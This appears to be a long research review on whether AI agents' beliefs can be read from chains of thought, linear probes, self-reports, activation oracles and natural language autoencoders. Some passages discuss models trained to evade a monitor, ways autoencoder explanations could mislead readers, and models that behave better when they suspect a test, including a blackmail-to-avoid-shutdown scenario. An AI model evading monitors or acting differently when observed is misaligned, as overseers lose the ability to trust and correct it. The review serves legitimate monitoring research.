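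Developers may be able to reverse part of the trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output, without using a monitor or labeled examples. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less informative, including one trained to compress its reasoning and one trained to evade a monitor. It also made reasoning more relevant to the final answer in models without this problem. However, the reward depends on the model's output, which for an agent is its command. The reasoning could therefore better predict which file the agent will move but still omit whether the agent thinks that file is locked.

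## Does the agent already hold the current state, or work it out while reasoning?

In Mouseli and Moayedi's file-lock task, the facts change during the episode, unlike those in the exam questions used in most experiments on chains of thought. The agent could work out the new lock value as each announcement arrives and carry the result forward, or it could do nothing with the announcements until it has to choose a command. If it waits, a probe applied before the reasoning can't detect a belief about the current lock value, because the agent hasn't formed one yet.

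### A sample episode

The environment contains three log files and a file called report.txt. Besides archiving the unlocked log files, the agent has to finish with report.txt locked. It has at most eight turns, with one command in each, and the background job flips a random lock after the second, fourth and sixth commands. In one recorded episode, alpha.log was already in the archive, and the other two log files changed as follows:

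| Point in the episode | Announcement | beta.log | gamma.log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | locked | locked |
| After command 2 (list the folder) | gamma.log toggled | locked | unlocked |
| After command 4 (move gamma.log) | beta.log toggled | unlocked | unlocked |
| After command 6 (move beta.log) | beta.log toggled | locked | unlocked |

The agent sees the starting values and the announcements, but not the later values in the last two columns. After command 2, it can infer that gamma.log is unlocked, because the file started locked and has flipped once. In this episode, Qwen3-8B checked the lock on gamma.log before moving it, and did the same for beta.log. Checking is safe, but each check uses one of the eight turns.

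### Generating reasoning and keeping it

Reasoning could help the agent by giving it more computation just before it acts, or by leaving text it can use on later turns. To separate these effects, Mouseli and Moayedi varied whether the model reasoned before each command and how much of its earlier text stayed in the prompt. Every condition kept all observations and executed commands in the prompt, so the agent always had the evidence it needed. The violation rate is the share of attempts to move or delete a file in the logs folder that targeted a locked file.

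| Condition | Qwen3-8B, 8 turns | Qwen3.5-9B, 8 turns | Qwen3-8B, 16 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 22.8% | 15.2% | 28.5% |
| Reasoning, with only earlier commands kept | 1.9% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Reasoning, with earlier replies kept | 2.3% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Reasoning, with earlier replies and reasoning kept | 1.4% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

In eight-turn episodes, nearly all the improvement came from reasoning at the current turn. For Qwen3-8B, generating reasoning lowered the violation rate by 20.9 percentage points, while keeping earlier reasoning lowered it by another 0.5, which could be chance. The reasoning agent also archived more files per episode (1.43 versus 0.82), so caution alone doesn't explain its lower violation rate.

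Retention did lower the rate by 2.8 points in sixteen-turn episodes with seven toggles. It also helped when the model had to act without reasoning. On 400 saved decisions, keeping the earlier replies and reasoning cut Qwen3-8B's violations from 21 to 5, and Qwen3.5-9B's from 39 to 5. However, Qwen3.5-9B's violations fell partly because it did less. It safely moved log files 24 times, compared with 67 when it reasoned afresh with only its earlier commands in the prompt.

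On other tasks, keeping earlier reasoning sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, found that keeping it improved Qwen3-8B's results by about 3% to 5% on conversations that require several rounds of tool use. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, deleted all earlier reasoning from DeepSeek V4 Flash's history on 80 longer tasks, and its average score rose from 62.7 to 71.8. But in tests that started from a fixed point in a task, deleting all the reasoning lowered the score from 0.872 to 0.675. Once the agent had written the relevant code to disk, clearing later reasoning made no difference.

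Wang and colleagues conclude that old reasoning matters most while it is the only place a derived result appears. That fits the file-lock task, where the agent can always work out the locks again from its history.

### When a correct note goes out of date

A retained note such as "beta.log is unlocked" becomes wrong as soon as the lock flips. Mouseli and Moayedi selected 75 histories per model in which the agent's latest note correctly described a file as unlocked. They then compared the agent's next command with and without a new announcement that the file's lock had flipped.

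Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 36 of the 75 histories with no announcement and in 31 with one, although the file was now locked. The note contributed to these mistakes, since the model moved the newly locked file in only 10 histories when the prompt kept only the earlier commands. With reasoning, the announcement reduced Qwen3-8B's moves from 52 to 21. Qwen3.5-9B responded more strongly to the announcement. Its moves fell from 33 to 17 without reasoning and from 40 to 1 with it. It often checked the lock instead.

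In all 21 of Qwen3-8B's remaining errors, the written reasoning concluded that the file was unlocked, so anyone reading it could have seen the false belief before the agent acted on it. The same file had flipped earlier in each history, and in 11 cases the model wrote that it had flipped "again" but still reached the wrong conclusion. Numbering the announcements and explaining that each one was a separate event cut these errors from 26 to 13 in a new run.

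### Answers and probes after a toggle

To get a self-report, Mouseli and Moayedi asked the model whether a file was currently locked and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

$$s=\log p(\text{locked})-\log p(\text{unlocked})$$

AUROC measured how well this score matched the true state. Here, it is the probability that a random locked file scores higher than a random unlocked one. A value below 0.5 means the score still contains information about the lock, but reversed, with unlocked files tending to score higher.

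The researchers separated files whose last written lock value was still correct from files that had flipped an odd number of times since then:

| Model | Reasoning before the question | Written value is current | Written value is outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | no | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | no | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | yes | 0.89 | 0.56 |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B tended to answer with the outdated value. If it had ignored the toggles completely and reported old values as reliably as current ones, its AUROC on outdated values would have been about 0.01. The toggles therefore probably had some effect on its answers, but usually not enough to reverse them.

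Reasoning corrected many of Qwen3-8B's answers but did not improve Qwen3.5-9B's answers about outdated values. Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning was shorter, with a median of 162 tokens compared with 1,717, so it may often not have mentioned the file in question.

Linear probes on Qwen3-8B, applied at the last token before the model started writing, also did worse on outdated values. Their AUROC was 0.47 to 0.69 on those and 0.83 to 0.97 on current values, depending on the file and layer. Unlike the model's answers, the probes did not consistently favor the old value. On Qwen3.5-9B, probes on early layers did favor it, while those on later layers were closer to chance.

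The probes' overall accuracy hides this failure. On Qwen3-8B, their balanced accuracy (the mean of their accuracies on locked and unlocked files) averaged 0.79. A classifier using only word frequencies in the transcript scored 0.77, and a rule that repeated the last written value scored 0.76. In the saved prompts used for the table above, that rule would be right about 74% of the time, because most of the locks had not flipped since their value was last written. The probes could therefore score well by detecting what was written in the transcript.

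In a harder test, the researchers used pairs of histories that differed only in whether a file started locked or unlocked, and both included one later flip of the lock. A good classifier should give a higher "locked" score to the history that ends with the file locked. The word-frequency classifier never ranked a pair correctly. Qwen3-8B's probes ranked 11% of pairs correctly at layer 8 and 51% at layer 20, their best result. On pairs without a flip, they ranked 80% to 91% correctly.

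Despite these results, the activations may still contain the current value. The probes read only one token. Mouseli and Moayedi also trained them on current and outdated cases together, so the probes may have learned mainly to detect the written value. Probes trained on true labels can misstate an agent's belief for the same reason. But the model's answer was also wrong, even though it could draw on every token in the prompt.

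### Giving the agent another history's reasoning

If the agent works out the locks in its reasoning, replacing that reasoning should change its command. Mouseli and Moayedi generated reasoning for both versions of each pair, then gave each version the reasoning written for the other. The table counts how often the agent moved the file after its lock had flipped once:

| Reasoning given | Qwen3-8B, file locked now | Qwen3-8B, file unlocked now | Qwen3.5-9B, file locked now | Qwen3.5-9B, file unlocked now |
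|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 122 | 4 of 122 | 98 of 303 | 13 of 303 |
| Its own | 4 of 122 | 37 of 122 | 7 of 303 | 12 of 303 |
| Written for the other version | 39 of 122 | 4 of 122 | 12 of 303 | 7 of 303 |

Without reasoning, both models followed the outdated value more than the current one. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B followed the current value more, but after the swap it again followed the outdated one more. When only the history changed, Qwen3-8B's decision about whether to move the file changed in at most two pairs. After a swap, a monitor that calculated the correct lock from the history would therefore predict the wrong command, while one that read the reasoning would usually predict the right one.

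Reasoning made Qwen3.5-9B move far fewer locked files but did not make it move more unlocked ones, so swapping the reasoning between the locked and unlocked versions had little effect. The model followed swapped reasoning much more clearly when the lock had never flipped. In those pairs, it moved the locked file in 41 of 104 cases after reading reasoning written for the unlocked version, and in none after reading its own reasoning for the locked version.

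The command depended on more than the stated lock value. In pairs without a flip, the researchers reversed only the explicit statements about the lock in the model's finished reasoning. This shifted the model's answer about the lock but changed whether it moved the file in only one pair. In one case, Qwen3.5-9B's edited reasoning listed alpha.log as unlocked but still contained the conclusion "don't touch", and the agent didn't move the file. Once the reasoning contains a plan, the agent may follow it even if the belief that led to it has changed.

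### A correct table of the locks

Not knowing the locks doesn't seem to be the agent's only problem, because telling it the correct values didn't fully fix its behavior. Mouseli and Moayedi placed an accurate table of every file's lock and location just before the command, without any reasoning. Both models then answered questions about the locks almost perfectly, but the table reduced violations less than reasoning did. Qwen3-8B's violation rate fell from 49% to 32% with the table and to 6% with its own reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B's rate fell from 40% to 16% with the table and to 4% with reasoning. These rates are higher than in full episodes because they come from selected later turns.

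The table also made Qwen3-8B act more and check less. Over 400 prompts, it checked a lock 18 times instead of 155. A smaller share of its attempts broke the rule, but it made more attempts, so violations rose from 21 to 32. Replacing the reasoning with an equal number of dots did not reproduce the improvement, so the length of the reasoning doesn't explain its benefit. Reasoning about an unrelated episode didn't reproduce the improvement either.

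Many of the mistakes made without reasoning did not involve tracking toggles. Qwen3-8B broke the rule on log files 112 times in the main episodes, and in 106 of those cases the last written value was "locked" and was still correct. When values were unchanged like this, its answers about the lock were almost always right. Reasoning in this task therefore both updates the lock values and connects a particular file's lock to the rule about locked files. An estimate of the agent's belief can help explain failures to update, but an agent that moves a file it would correctly describe as locked has failed to connect the lock to the rule.

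### The question and the command use different information

When an experimenter asks about a lock, the model may not use the same information that it uses to choose a command. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this with patching, using pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a file was locked. They ended each prompt with either the question about the lock or the marker that opens a command, with no reasoning in either case. They then ran the unlocked version while copying in activations from the locked version, at one layer and one group of tokens. Let $o_U$ and $o_L$ be the model's outputs on the unlocked and locked versions, and $o_P$ its output on the patched run. The patch then recovers this fraction of the difference:

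$$\frac{o_P-o_U}{o_L-o_U}$$

For the question, the output was the score $s$, and for the command it was the log-probability of moving the file.

In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, copying the history after the original statement of the lock recovered up to 0.57 of the effect on the command, but at most 0.19 of the effect on the answer. Copying the words of the question recovered up to 0.72 of the effect on the answer. Qwen3.5-9B showed the same pattern. So the model had passed some information about the lock to later parts of the history before the question, and it used that information to produce the command. The answer depended more on what the model gathered while reading the question.

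Part of this difference comes from the comparison itself, because the question names the file and gives the model 38 more tokens in which to look it up, while the command marker does neither. But an experimenter who interrupts an agent to ask what it believes always gives it this kind of help, so the answer may have played no part in the agent's action.

A probe can also find a direction in the activations that has little effect on either the answer or the command. At the end of the question, one probe identified the lock almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Yet copying only the part of the activations along its direction recovered at most 0.02 of the effect on the answer. Copying along the average difference between the locked and unlocked versions recovered nearly all of the effect at that token. But at the last token before a command, copying along this second direction recovered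 at most 0.02 of the effect on the command.

### Is there a belief to read before the reasoning?

For a lock that has never flipped, Qwen3-8B has usable information before it reasons, and both its answers and its activations show it. After a flip, the model may have no settled belief about the current value. When it could not reason, its answer and its command both clearly favored the current lock in 0 of the 122 pairs with one flip. For Qwen3.5-9B, both did so in 3 of 303 pairs.

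A study of a different task supports the idea that models often work out the current state only when they need it. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave CodeLlama-13B stories in which people put objects into boxes, removed them or moved them, followed by a question about one box. At the last token of the question, linear probes identified that box's contents with almost 90% accuracy. Probes for the location of every object across all the boxes stayed below 30%, compared with about 12% by chance. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the information it needs when the question appears, instead of tracking all the boxes as it reads.

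Their probes could have missed a representation of the state spread across many tokens, but the transformer architecture also favors working out the state in writing. Information moves from lower layers to higher ones, so if each new state depends on the previous one, it must appear in a higher layer, and a long enough series of updates runs out of layers. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) explain in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that writing a result down returns it to the bottom of the network, where every layer can use it. But some kinds of updates can be combined in far fewer layers, and a single lock flip shouldn't use up Qwen3-8B's 36 layers. Limited depth alone can't explain the model's errors, which suggests that it had not learned to make such updates reliably without writing.

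Other failures occur even though the current value is available. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, studied conversations in which a user states a new preference, such as wanting to learn by reading instead of visually. When Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old preference, a linear probe still gave the current one an average probability of 84.8%. They found that the model's attention favored the older statements. The model only has to select the latest value in these conversations, whereas a toggle announcement requires it to compute a value that may not appear in the text.

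Researchers therefore need to specify at what point they are estimating a belief. Suppose a probe gives "unlocked" for beta.log before the agent reasons, and the agent then counts the flips, concludes that the file is locked, and leaves it alone. The early estimate might have been correct at the time, but the agent acted on a later belief. To explain what the agent did, researchers should estimate the belief after the reasoning and check that their method works on values that have changed since they were last written down. In the grid experiment described earlier, single-token probes recovered less of the map after the reasoning than before it, so the written reasoning may be the better source.

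Mouseli and Moayedi ran their main tests on two small models, in a small file system where the full history was always visible. Retained reasoning may matter more when software cuts or summarises the history. Reasoning also lowered the violation rate at all five sizes of Qwen3 they tried, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but all their models came from one developer, and larger models might update a few locks without writing anything. Reasoning doesn't guarantee success on longer histories. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 operations in a warehouse or a software release, then asked about the current state. With reasoning, Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Opus answered 18, although nine of Opus's responses ran out of space. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the prompt stated the final state directly.

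## Do agents know more about hidden facts than they say?

An agent that counts correctly in the file-lock task can be certain of every lock, but a poker player can't be certain of an opponent's card, however well it reasons. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu studied hidden facts that, like the opponent's card, an agent can't be certain of. They compared the predictions of linear probes on a model's activations with the model's own answers about the same facts, using Llama 3.1 70B from Meta, Qwen3 32B from Alibaba and GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI.

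### Three games

The simplest of the three is a matrix game. In each round, two players choose A or B at the same time, and a payoff table gives the points for each combination. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model doesn't know. The model sees a history of up to 30 rounds and chooses its next move.

In Generalized Kuhn Poker, the hidden fact is an opponent's card. Three language models each get one card from a deck numbered 1 to 20 and bet over three rounds. The highest card wins the pot.

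In the party game The Chameleon, played here by four language models, everyone sees 16 words from a category such as historical periods. Three players know the secret word, but the fourth, the chameleon, does not. Each player says one word related to the secret, and then they vote on who the chameleon is. If the secret is "industrial revolution", the three who know it might say "factory", "steam" and "coal". The chameleon tries to work out the secret word, while the others try to identify the chameleon.

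The prompts told the models to reply with their move and nothing else, so they wrote no reasoning first.

### Probes against self-reports

The probes read the activations at the point where the model chose its move. To get a self-report, the researchers kept the same context and added a question, such as which card Player 0 was most likely to have. Probes were more accurate for four of the five facts:

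| Game | Fact to identify | Labeled games used to train the probe | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix game | Opponent's probability of playing A | 2,600 | Probe |
| Matrix game | Equilibrium strategies | 2,600 | Probe |
| Poker | Opponent's card | 1,300 | Probe |
| The Chameleon | Who the chameleon is | about 760 | Probe |
| The Chameleon | The secret word | none | Self-report |

The researchers trained a probe for every fact except the secret word. Because the possible words change with the category, they instead compared the activations with the model's own vectors for the 16 words. This method performed poorly, but they hadn't tuned it to find the right word, so the result doesn't show that the chameleon's activations contained less information about the word than its answer did.

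The payoffs in the prompt determine the equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own, so it isn't a hidden fact in the usual sense. The self-reports did worse here than always giving the most common answer, which makes them a weak baseline for the probe.

A linear predictor that used only the payoffs and past moves predicted the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did. Much of what the probe found may just be how often the opponent had played A. The same kind of predictor did no better than chance on the equilibrium, so the probe's result there is better evidence that the model had computed something.

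### What the probe learns from its labels

The probe learned from hundreds or thousands of games labeled with the answers, while the model received no such examples before its self-report. The probe therefore has information about the opponents that the model may never have had. In poker, for example, the probe can learn from the labels how the opposing language models tend to bet with strong and weak cards.

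The advantage can be large even in a matrix game. The experimenters drew the opponent's probability of playing A uniformly between 0 and 1. If the opponent has played A in both rounds so far, a model might report the observed frequency, 100%. Someone who knew this distribution would say 75%. Averaged over all opponents who might produce this history, the first answer misses the true probability by 25 percentage points and the second by about 16. A trained probe can learn this correction even if the model never makes it.

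Calibrating a model's self-report a little can remove much of the gap between it and a probe. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), Villuri, Shaik and Doboli asked models whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions, although "no" was correct for half of them. A linear probe on its activations had an AUROC of 0.964. But the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.887, because the model usually favored "yes" more strongly when "yes" was correct.

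Moving the threshold between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect. In Qwen3-8B, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the model's output scores. Most of what looked like hidden knowledge was therefore available without reading the activations.

In another task, an ant made two or three moves on a grid, and the 0.6B model had to check a claim about where the ant ended up. A probe of the model's activations scored 0.704, compared with 0.587 for the model's output scores. Both were close to chance on longer paths, so the probe wasn't simply solving the problem itself.

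Sobotka and colleagues did not correct the self-reports in a comparable way. They could fit a correction to the model's output probabilities using the probe's training games, or show the model several finished hands with the cards revealed. So far, their comparison shows that the activations contain useful information that the model's direct answers lack, but not how much of that information the model could report with a little help. Reasoning may also help, since GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, gave much more accurate self-reports on almost every task than the models that answered directly.

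### An inaccurate report may still be the agent's view

The comparison scores self-reports and probes against the truth, but an agent's beliefs can be wrong. If the agent mistakenly thinks Player 2 is the chameleon, a self-report of "Player 2" is a better estimate of its belief than a probe result that correctly identifies the chameleon. Sobotka and colleagues define an "internal belief" as whatever estimate a linear probe can extract from the activations behind the action, and say this doesn't presuppose that the model uses that estimate. Under this definition, "the agent knows more than it says" means that a probe can extract more information from its activations than its answers contain.

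Their own data partly support the self-reports. In matrix games, probes on the activations as the model chose a move could predict what it would say if asked, and did so more easily than they could predict the truth. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses an experiment that interrupted a guessing game to ask a model which secret it had chosen, and raises the worry that the answer may show only what the model favors once asked. If probes can predict the answer before the question, at least some of its basis was already there, though a probe could also infer the likely answer from the history.

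Self-reports can be overconfident about the world and still predict what an agent does. *MafiaScope* (2026) analyzes 30 games in which DeepSeek agents played Mafia, a game where players try to identify hidden enemies. When agents reported a player's role with at least 80% confidence, they were right only 61.4% of the time. Yet in 176 of 204 cases (86.3%), an agent's next vote was for the player it had named as its top suspect, compared with 23.5% for random choice.

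The link is much weaker when the agent has to calculate what its belief implies. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) tested three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters on five small games, including two kinds of poker, and asked them about the opponent's hidden state. Their stated beliefs were only 16% to 29% of the way from a uniform guess to the Bayesian answer for an opponent playing an equilibrium strategy. Where a model's moves varied with the situation, they were best responses to its stated belief at rates between 4 percentage points below chance and 19 above.

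An agent can vote for its top suspect without any calculation, but to choose a bet it has to work out the value of everything that could follow. If its bet doesn't match the belief it stated, it may not have held that belief, or it may have failed to work out the best move. Agents can fail even when the step from belief to action is simple. Okcu and colleagues found cases in which an agent correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and then walked into it.

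### Facts that take several steps to infer

Sobotka and colleagues also tested how much inference a model could do before its next move. They told the model that its opponent was one of two types and varied how it could tell the types apart.

In the one-step version, the prompt might specify that the first type plays A 28% of the time and the second 63%. The model has to estimate how often the opponent has played A and choose the type whose rate is closer. In the two-step version, each type plays differently in blue and red rounds, so the model has to keep separate counts. In the three-step version, the prompt gives only each type's payoffs, and the model must first derive how each would play. With the payoffs in the sample prompt, the first type plays A about 51% of the time in equilibrium and the second 70%.

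For the larger models, probes identified the type more than 75% of the time in the one-step version but less than 65% in the two-step version, where chance is 50%. With three steps, accuracy stayed level or fell further, in some cases almost to chance. Self-reports and a nonlinear probe also became less accurate, so the decline wasn't only a limitation of linear probes.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on the two-step games than on the one-step games when they could reason in writing, so the two-step games did not simply contain less evidence. The researchers suggest that a second pair of strategies gives another chance to tell the types apart. The three-step result is harder to interpret because equilibria such as 51% and 70% are difficult for anyone to distinguish from a short history. Comparing the model's score with an ideal observer's would show how much of the decline comes from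 the model.

A model may not need to identify the opponent's type to choose the best response. In a related test that gave the payoffs in every version, Llama chose the best response 94% of the time in the three-step version and Qwen did so 86% of the time, although the type was hardest to decode in that version. The models may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without forming a belief about its type.

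The researchers also probed for individual moves in the history. In round 15, probes on Llama needed about 20 passes through the training data to decode the opponent's first and latest moves, and more to decode moves in the middle. If the opponent's strategy is fixed, the order of its moves carries no information, so a correct belief should weight them all equally. The result suggests that Llama may not do this, but it only measures how easily a probe can recover each move. A model can keep a clear trace of the first round without giving it too much weight in its estimate.

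### Measuring updates against Bayes' rule

A belief can be inaccurate because the agent started from the wrong place or because it handled new evidence badly. To isolate the second problem, researchers can look at how the belief changes. Take two hypotheses, $z$ and $z'$, and let $r_t$ be their odds after observation $o_t$, meaning the agent's probability for $z$ divided by its probability for $z'$. The observed update is the change in the logarithm of these odds:

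$$\Delta_t=\log r_t-\log r_{t-1}$$

According to Bayes' rule, this should equal the logarithm of how much better one hypothesis predicted the observation:

$$\Lambda_t=\log\frac{P(o_t\mid z)}{P(o_t\mid z')}$$

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between $\Delta_t$ and $\Lambda_t$ across many cases. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues introduced it in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?* (2025).

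Suppose the agent thinks the opponent is equally likely to be the type that plays A 28% of the time or the type that plays A 63% of the time, and the opponent then plays A. The expected update in favor of the second type is $\ln(0.63/0.28)\approx 0.81$, which should raise its probability from 0.50 to 0.69. If the decoded probability rises only to 0.60, the observed update is $\ln(0.60/0.40)\approx 0.41$, about half the expected size.

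An agent that always made half the correct update would still have a perfect BCC, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. Imran and colleagues therefore also report the slope of the line that best predicts observed updates from expected ones. The slope is 1 for a perfect Bayesian and 0.5 for this agent. Neither the BCC nor the slope depends on whether the agent's initial belief was sensible.

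Imran and colleagues applied the measure to the probabilities that pretrained models assign to text. In the examples they list, the BCC ranges from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for a Qwen2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters. Larger models generally scored higher, but every slope was below 0.5.

Sobotka and colleagues extended the BCC to probes and self-reports. At the start of a game, the probes' updates followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the self-reports' updates. Both then became less coherent. The BCC for probes fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 in matrix games, and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. In matrix games, Llama's slope began near 1 and later fell below it, which the researchers interpret as a shift to under-updating. Self-reports from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also became less coherent, but more slowly.

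Some of this decline may come from the measure. By round 10 in the example above, an ideal observer facing the second type would typically give that type a probability of about 0.93. At probabilities this high, small errors have a large effect on the logarithms. If the agent's belief is at 0.90 and the opponent plays A, it should rise to 0.95. A rise to 0.92 is three percentage points short, but on the logarithmic scale the update is less than a third of the correct size. A probe that is slightly too cautious near 0 and 1 would therefore make the agent appear to ignore late evidence.

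The expected updates in the other two games are also less certain. In poker, the researchers calculated them from how likely the opponent's model was to make the same bet with each possible card. An agent that misjudges how its opponent plays could update correctly given its own beliefs about the opponent and still get a low score.

A low slope can result from a weak correlation even when individual updates aren't too small, because the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the spread of the observed updates to the spread of the expected ones. In the results of Imran and colleagues, dividing the slopes by the correlations gives ratios of about 0.5 to 0.74, so those models' updates were too small overall. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain found that updates to Llama 3.1 70B's stated beliefs during two-player poker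 were three to six times too large and had a correlation of only about 0.06 with the correct updates. If both figures referred to log-odds, the slope would be only about 0.2 to 0.4, even though the model overreacted.

### From the decoded belief to the move

To test whether the decoded information affects play, Sobotka and colleagues steered the models by adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations. In poker, for example, they pushed the model toward "my opponent has a high card". They then checked whether its move probabilities came closer to those it gave when the opponent actually had a high card and bet accordingly.

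Steering moved play in the right direction in around 70% of matrix-game trials, where chance is 50%. The result was close to chance for GPT-OSS-20B in poker. It was also close to chance in The Chameleon, where the researchers steered with the same untrained word vectors that had performed poorly in the comparison with self-reports.

These figures count any movement toward the target, however small, so 70% doesn't mean that the belief controlled the move. But the direction a probe uses for decoding may work poorly for changing what the model does, as it did in the file-lock task, so the weak effects don't rule out a stronger influence from the same information elsewhere in the activations.

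Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' moves much more than leaving it in the activations, but did not reliably raise their payoffs. A model can have a correct, prominent belief and still not work out the best response to it. The models were also biased toward certain letters. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response to the decoded belief, but gave B a much lower probability when B was best. The bias stayed with the same letter when the researchers listed B first. Stating the belief in the prompt partly reduced the bias.

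The researchers also calculated the best move for each decoded belief in the matrix games. Playing that move would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. For Llama, it would have achieved 96% of the improvement possible with knowledge of the opponent's true strategy. A trained probe supplied the estimate and a program chose the move, so this doesn't prove that Llama held an accurate belief and ignored it. But the models would also have done better by responding optimally to their self-reports, which needed no probe.

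GPT-5.4 mini came much closer to choosing the best response to its stated belief in games with two actions, where switching to that response would have improved its payoff in only 8.5% of trials. With three actions, switching would have improved its payoff in 28.1% of trials.

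## Can activations be translated into sentences about what a model believes?

A probe can detect only what researchers trained it to detect, such as whether a file is locked or which card an opponent has. Sometimes an investigator can see that a model is behaving strangely but doesn't know which of its beliefs to probe for.

Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written in English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) investigated this with a tool that turns activations into English text. In the Russian case, the text described the user as a non-native English speaker whose first language was Russian, well before the model wrote anything in Russian. The researchers suspected that the training data contained foreign-language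 conversations with only the prompt translated into English, and they later found such data. Nobody had a reason to train a probe for the user's native language, though one might have detected the same belief.

### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes a version in which the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. The oracle's prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens, and software inserts the studied model's activations at the placeholders. The oracle then writes an answer.

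Researchers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they know. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes training on yes/no questions about a text, such as whether its tone is positive, and on predicting the words before or after the token that an activation came from. The prediction exercises need no hand-written labels, and they made up about 600,000 of roughly a million training examples. Researchers hope the oracle can then answer new kinds of questions, such as "Does the agent think beta.log is locked?"

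But the question can suggest an answer. If a researcher asks whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, the oracle might answer yes because that sounds plausible. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered test scores by about 10%. An oracle can also consistently miss a particular concept, so *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words.

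### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions and no labels. It consists of two models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation vector in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes four or five short snippets describing it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only these snippets and tries to reproduce the vector. If $a$ is the original activation and $z$ is the verbalizer's explanation, training minimizes the average squared error

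$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2,\qquad z\sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot\mid a)$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. The researchers scale every activation to length 1, so only its direction matters.

At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start that uses summaries. They cut texts off at random points and save the activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 then summarizes each text, focusing on the information a model would need to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

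The next stage is reinforcement learning. In the NLAs for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and the reconstructor turns each one into a vector. Training then makes the verbalizer more likely to write explanations like those that led to close reconstructions. The reconstructor learns from the same explanations by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from writing too differently from how it wrote after the warm start.

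The researchers measure progress by the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a-\bar a\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar a$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The warm start typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, the rise from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

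### A good reconstruction doesn't require a true sentence

The loss compares two vectors and does not check the text that connects them. If the verbalizer swapped "locked" and "unlocked" in its explanations, and the reconstructor swapped them back before computing its vector, every reconstruction would be as good as before, but a person reading the explanations would think that locked things were unlocked and the reverse. Denamganaï (2026) proves more generally, in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, that any consistent relabeling of the explanations leaves every reconstruction score unchanged, so no score can certify that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean.

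The warm start and the penalty keep the explanations in ordinary English. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled even as the variance explained increased. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a private code in the finished NLAs. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French only slightly lowered the variance explained.

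Ordinary errors are harder to rule out. The lock on one file probably accounts for a tiny part of the variation in an agent's activations, so the verbalizer could misreport the lock and lose almost no reward. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which researchers initialized an NLA to make implausible claims. That NLA reconstructed activations nearly as well as the standard version, although only about a tenth as many of its claims were judged plausible.

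### Does the model believe it is being tested?

Developers test how a model behaves in simulated situations, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. If the model suspects a test, it may behave better than it would in real use. There are no correct labels for the model's belief about whether it is being tested, because the experimenter knows whether the situation is a test but has no record of whether the model thinks so, and no formula gives the probability the model ought to assign.

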